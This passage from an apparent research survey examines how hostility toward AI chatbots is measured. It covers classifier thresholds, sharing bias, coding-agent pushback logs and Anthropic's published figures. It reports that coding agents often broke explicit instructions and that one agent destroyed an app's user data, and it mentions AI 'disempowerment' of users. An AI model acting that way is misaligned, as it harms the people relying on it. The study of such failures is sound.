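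The harassment labels have the same problem, as did the published harassment totals for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Jailbreaks are easier to interpret, because the person trying to get around the rules is normally the user. But the 0.5% isn't a rate of attempts, because a jailbreak the chatbot refused may do too little harm to score 50, and a conversation about how jailbreaks work might get the label without containing an attempt.

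The release records who wrote each message, so a researcher could label the users' messages alone and ask whom each one targets.

### How the tool and threshold change the rate

*sharetrawl* also has labels for single messages, from four different tools. The dataset calls each message a turn, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it:

| Tool | A message counts as flagged when | Messages scored | Flagged |
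|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Its toxicity score is at least 0.5 | 1,985,426 | 1.69% |
| OpenAI Moderation | OpenAI's own thresholds say so | 1,426,296 | 2.79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | The models' verdict says so | 2,451,844 | 2.98% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Its probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.9 | 1,985,426 | 4.80% |

Llama Guard flagged 2.8 times as many messages as Detoxify, though both scored the same number. The OpenAI Moderation figure is provisional because that tool has scored 57% of the messages so far, in file order rather than at random.

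The rates differ partly because the tools detect different things. Llama Guard may be the only one to flag a polite question about how to make a weapon, and Detoxify the only one to flag swearing at the chatbot. The highest rate in the table comes from a tool with no category for insults, so it can't be taken as the best estimate of hostility.

The threshold also affects the count, as it did for WildChat. ShareChat uses a Detoxify threshold of 0.1 and the newer count uses 0.5, so a message that scores 0.3 counts as toxic only in ShareChat. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and the number added depends on how many messages score between 0.1 and 0.5.

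No fixed factor converts the rate at one score threshold into the rate at another. If 17 of 1,000 messages score at least 0.5 and another 20 score between 0.1 and 0.5, the rate is 1.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.7% at 0.1. If 60 messages scored in that range instead of 20, the rate at 0.1 would be 7.7% and the rate at 0.5 would not change. The precision of the flags also changes with the threshold, so a precision measured at 0.5 can't be used to correct a rate measured at 0.1.

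The difference in threshold alone could explain why the newer dataset's rate is 1.69% and ShareChat's is 4.1%, so the gap doesn't show that users became politer. The 4.1% also covers only users, while the 1.69% includes chatbots, which Detoxify flagged less often in ShareChat, at 1.6%. Users and chatbots wrote about equally many messages in ShareChat, so its combined rate is about 2.9%. Yan and colleagues also describe using a multilingual version of Detoxify, while the newer dataset uses one trained on English comments.

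A fair comparison would require running the same version of Detoxify, with the same threshold, on users' messages in the same languages from both datasets. It would also need to account for the larger share of Grok conversations in the newer data.

*sharetrawl* publishes both the scores and the verdicts for its conversation labels, so anyone who thinks the cut-off of 50 is too strict or too lenient can recount with a different one.

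### What choosing to share does to the sample

People usually decide to share a conversation after it has happened. Yan and colleagues argue that this avoids the restraint that consent notices may have caused in corpora like WildChat. But shared conversations have another bias, because users choose which ones to publish.

The researchers expect people to share conversations that went well or were interesting, but not those in which the chatbot failed. That would exclude many of the situations that make users angry. The *sharetrawl* maintainers add that people also share what is funny or outrageous, which could include a successful jailbreak or a spectacular quarrel with a chatbot. Shared conversations could therefore make hostility look rarer or more common than it is.

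Users' choices about which conversations to share can greatly change the rate of hostility in a public sample. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (1%) contain hostility, and users share 5% of the calm ones. If they share 1% of the hostile ones, the public sample has 10 hostile conversations among 4,960, or 0.2%. If they share 20%, it has 200 among 5,150, or 3.9%. Correcting for this would require knowing how often people share each kind of conversation, which only the companies could measure.

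These datasets include only shared links that researchers could find, for instance because someone posted them on a forum or an archive saved them. People can also ask the maintainers of *sharetrawl* to remove a conversation, and those who regret how they behaved may be more likely to ask.

### Correction and pushback in coding-agent logs

Programmers often have to tell coding agents that something went wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from public GitHub repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records agent sessions, and had agreed to publish the records. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

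A language model read each prompt along with the earlier conversation and gave it one of four labels:

| Label | What the user does | Example from the labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out a mistake, adds missing information or changes direction | "you changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead | "undo that" |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "it's still crashing" |
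| Non-pushback | Moves the work forward | "now add a login page" |

The first three count as pushback. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

These labels don't measure hostility. A friendly user who changes their mind and asks for something else has made a correction. A polite bug report and one that ends with an insult are both failure reports, and an insult without any request fits none of the labels well. Counting pushback as abuse would imply that programmers mistreat Claude Code in almost half of their messages, when most of those messages could be ordinary instructions.

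The 46% pushback rate is uncertain. Two people who separately labelled 90 prompts agreed well (kappa 0.83), but the model that labelled the full dataset matched the human label on 67 of 100 prompts, or 79 if the three kinds of pushback count as one. Baumann and colleagues chose this model over a slightly more accurate one because it was much cheaper. If it mostly overcounted or mostly undercounted pushback, the true rate could be many points lower or higher.

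Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what provokes pushback. They studied 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from another logging tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer's reaction showed that the agent had gone wrong. A second pass removed episodes that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

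GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong, why, how much damage resulted and how the episode ended. The most common failure, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only time, effort or trust. None of the labels cover how the developer spoke to the agent.

Some developers abused their agents. Tang and colleagues print one episode for each of seven kinds of failure and warn that some contain profanity aimed at the agent. In one, the agent changed the settings of an app's login system, and the developer said this had destroyed existing users' data. The developer swore at the agent and insulted it, then did so again when its next changes would have deleted the data a second time.

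The researchers kept the original wording because they regard the strength of a developer's reaction as a sign of how serious the failure was, but they didn't measure that strength. Their severity label records damage to the system, so a small annoyance gets the same label whether the developer swears about it or reports it calmly. The printed episodes illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often developers swear.

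Searching SWE-chat for insults could supply a rate, but it would probably be too low for coding work in general. Sessions in which a developer abandons all of the agent's work never reach the public log, and those may be some of the angriest. Developers also know that anyone can read the logs in their repositories. The dataset covers a narrow group, with 589 users and about 16% of sessions from Entire.io's own repository.

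Studies of ordinary chat can also blur complaint and abuse. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) labels messages to ChatGPT "Frustration or Dissatisfaction" if they express irritation, impatience or plain disagreement with its output. Its examples include "ur wrong" and angry capitals, but a student who calmly disputes an answer gets the same label.

So the labels in SWE-chat, in the study of 20,574 sessions and in this study of ChatGPT don't separate abuse from criticism. They show that users often object to what an AI system has done, but not how often users insult or threaten it.

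### What Anthropic has published about its own users

AI companies can see conversations that users would never share, so researchers could check the public samples against the companies' figures. Anthropic has described abusive users several times, usually without saying how many there are.

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end persistently harmful or abusive conversations in its consumer chat service (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The company developed the feature mainly because it was uncertain whether its models have welfare that such conversations could harm. It calls these "extreme edge cases" and expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, but it does not report how many such cases there are.

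Even a count of ended conversations would be a poor measure of hostility. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to, so a single insult wouldn't qualify. The count could also include people who are never rude to Claude but keep asking for prohibited material, such as sexual content involving minors. The announcement is consistent with the low rates of insults and threats in the public corpora, but it doesn't confirm any particular number.

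Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Claude Code source code, which Anthropic accidentally released on 31 March 2026, searches users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log a match as negativity. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that the search doesn't change Claude's replies and is used to show whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

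Such a word list would share some weaknesses of the one Zeng and colleagues wrote for LMSYS-Chat-1M, including false matches. It could help detect a sudden change after an update, as long as the false matches stayed roughly constant. Its total would still combine anger at a bug with insults to Claude, and the magazine reports no rates from it.

Anthropic has published a rate for another rare problem, severe "disempowerment", in which an AI shapes someone's beliefs or actions so much that it compromises their judgment. Across 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, it found the potential for this in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject. A similar study of abuse looks feasible, since insults and threats are easier to define.

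Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received totals and summaries but never saw the conversations. Shao and colleagues' report that 0.9% of Claude.ai conversations were rude is probably based on one of these samples, since the size and dates match.

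The appendix gives reasons to treat such figures with care. Anthropic's published accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgments about users' emotions. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name problems where there are none, so the company recommends always offering an answer such as "nothing notable". To estimate how common something is, it recommends fixed categories over groups that Claude forms from free-text answers, because the names of those groups tend to describe their worst members.

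Privacy rules also remove some of the rarest behaviour. Anthropic withholds any group with too few conversations or accounts, so if only a handful of people in a sample had threatened Claude, the published results might not mention threats.
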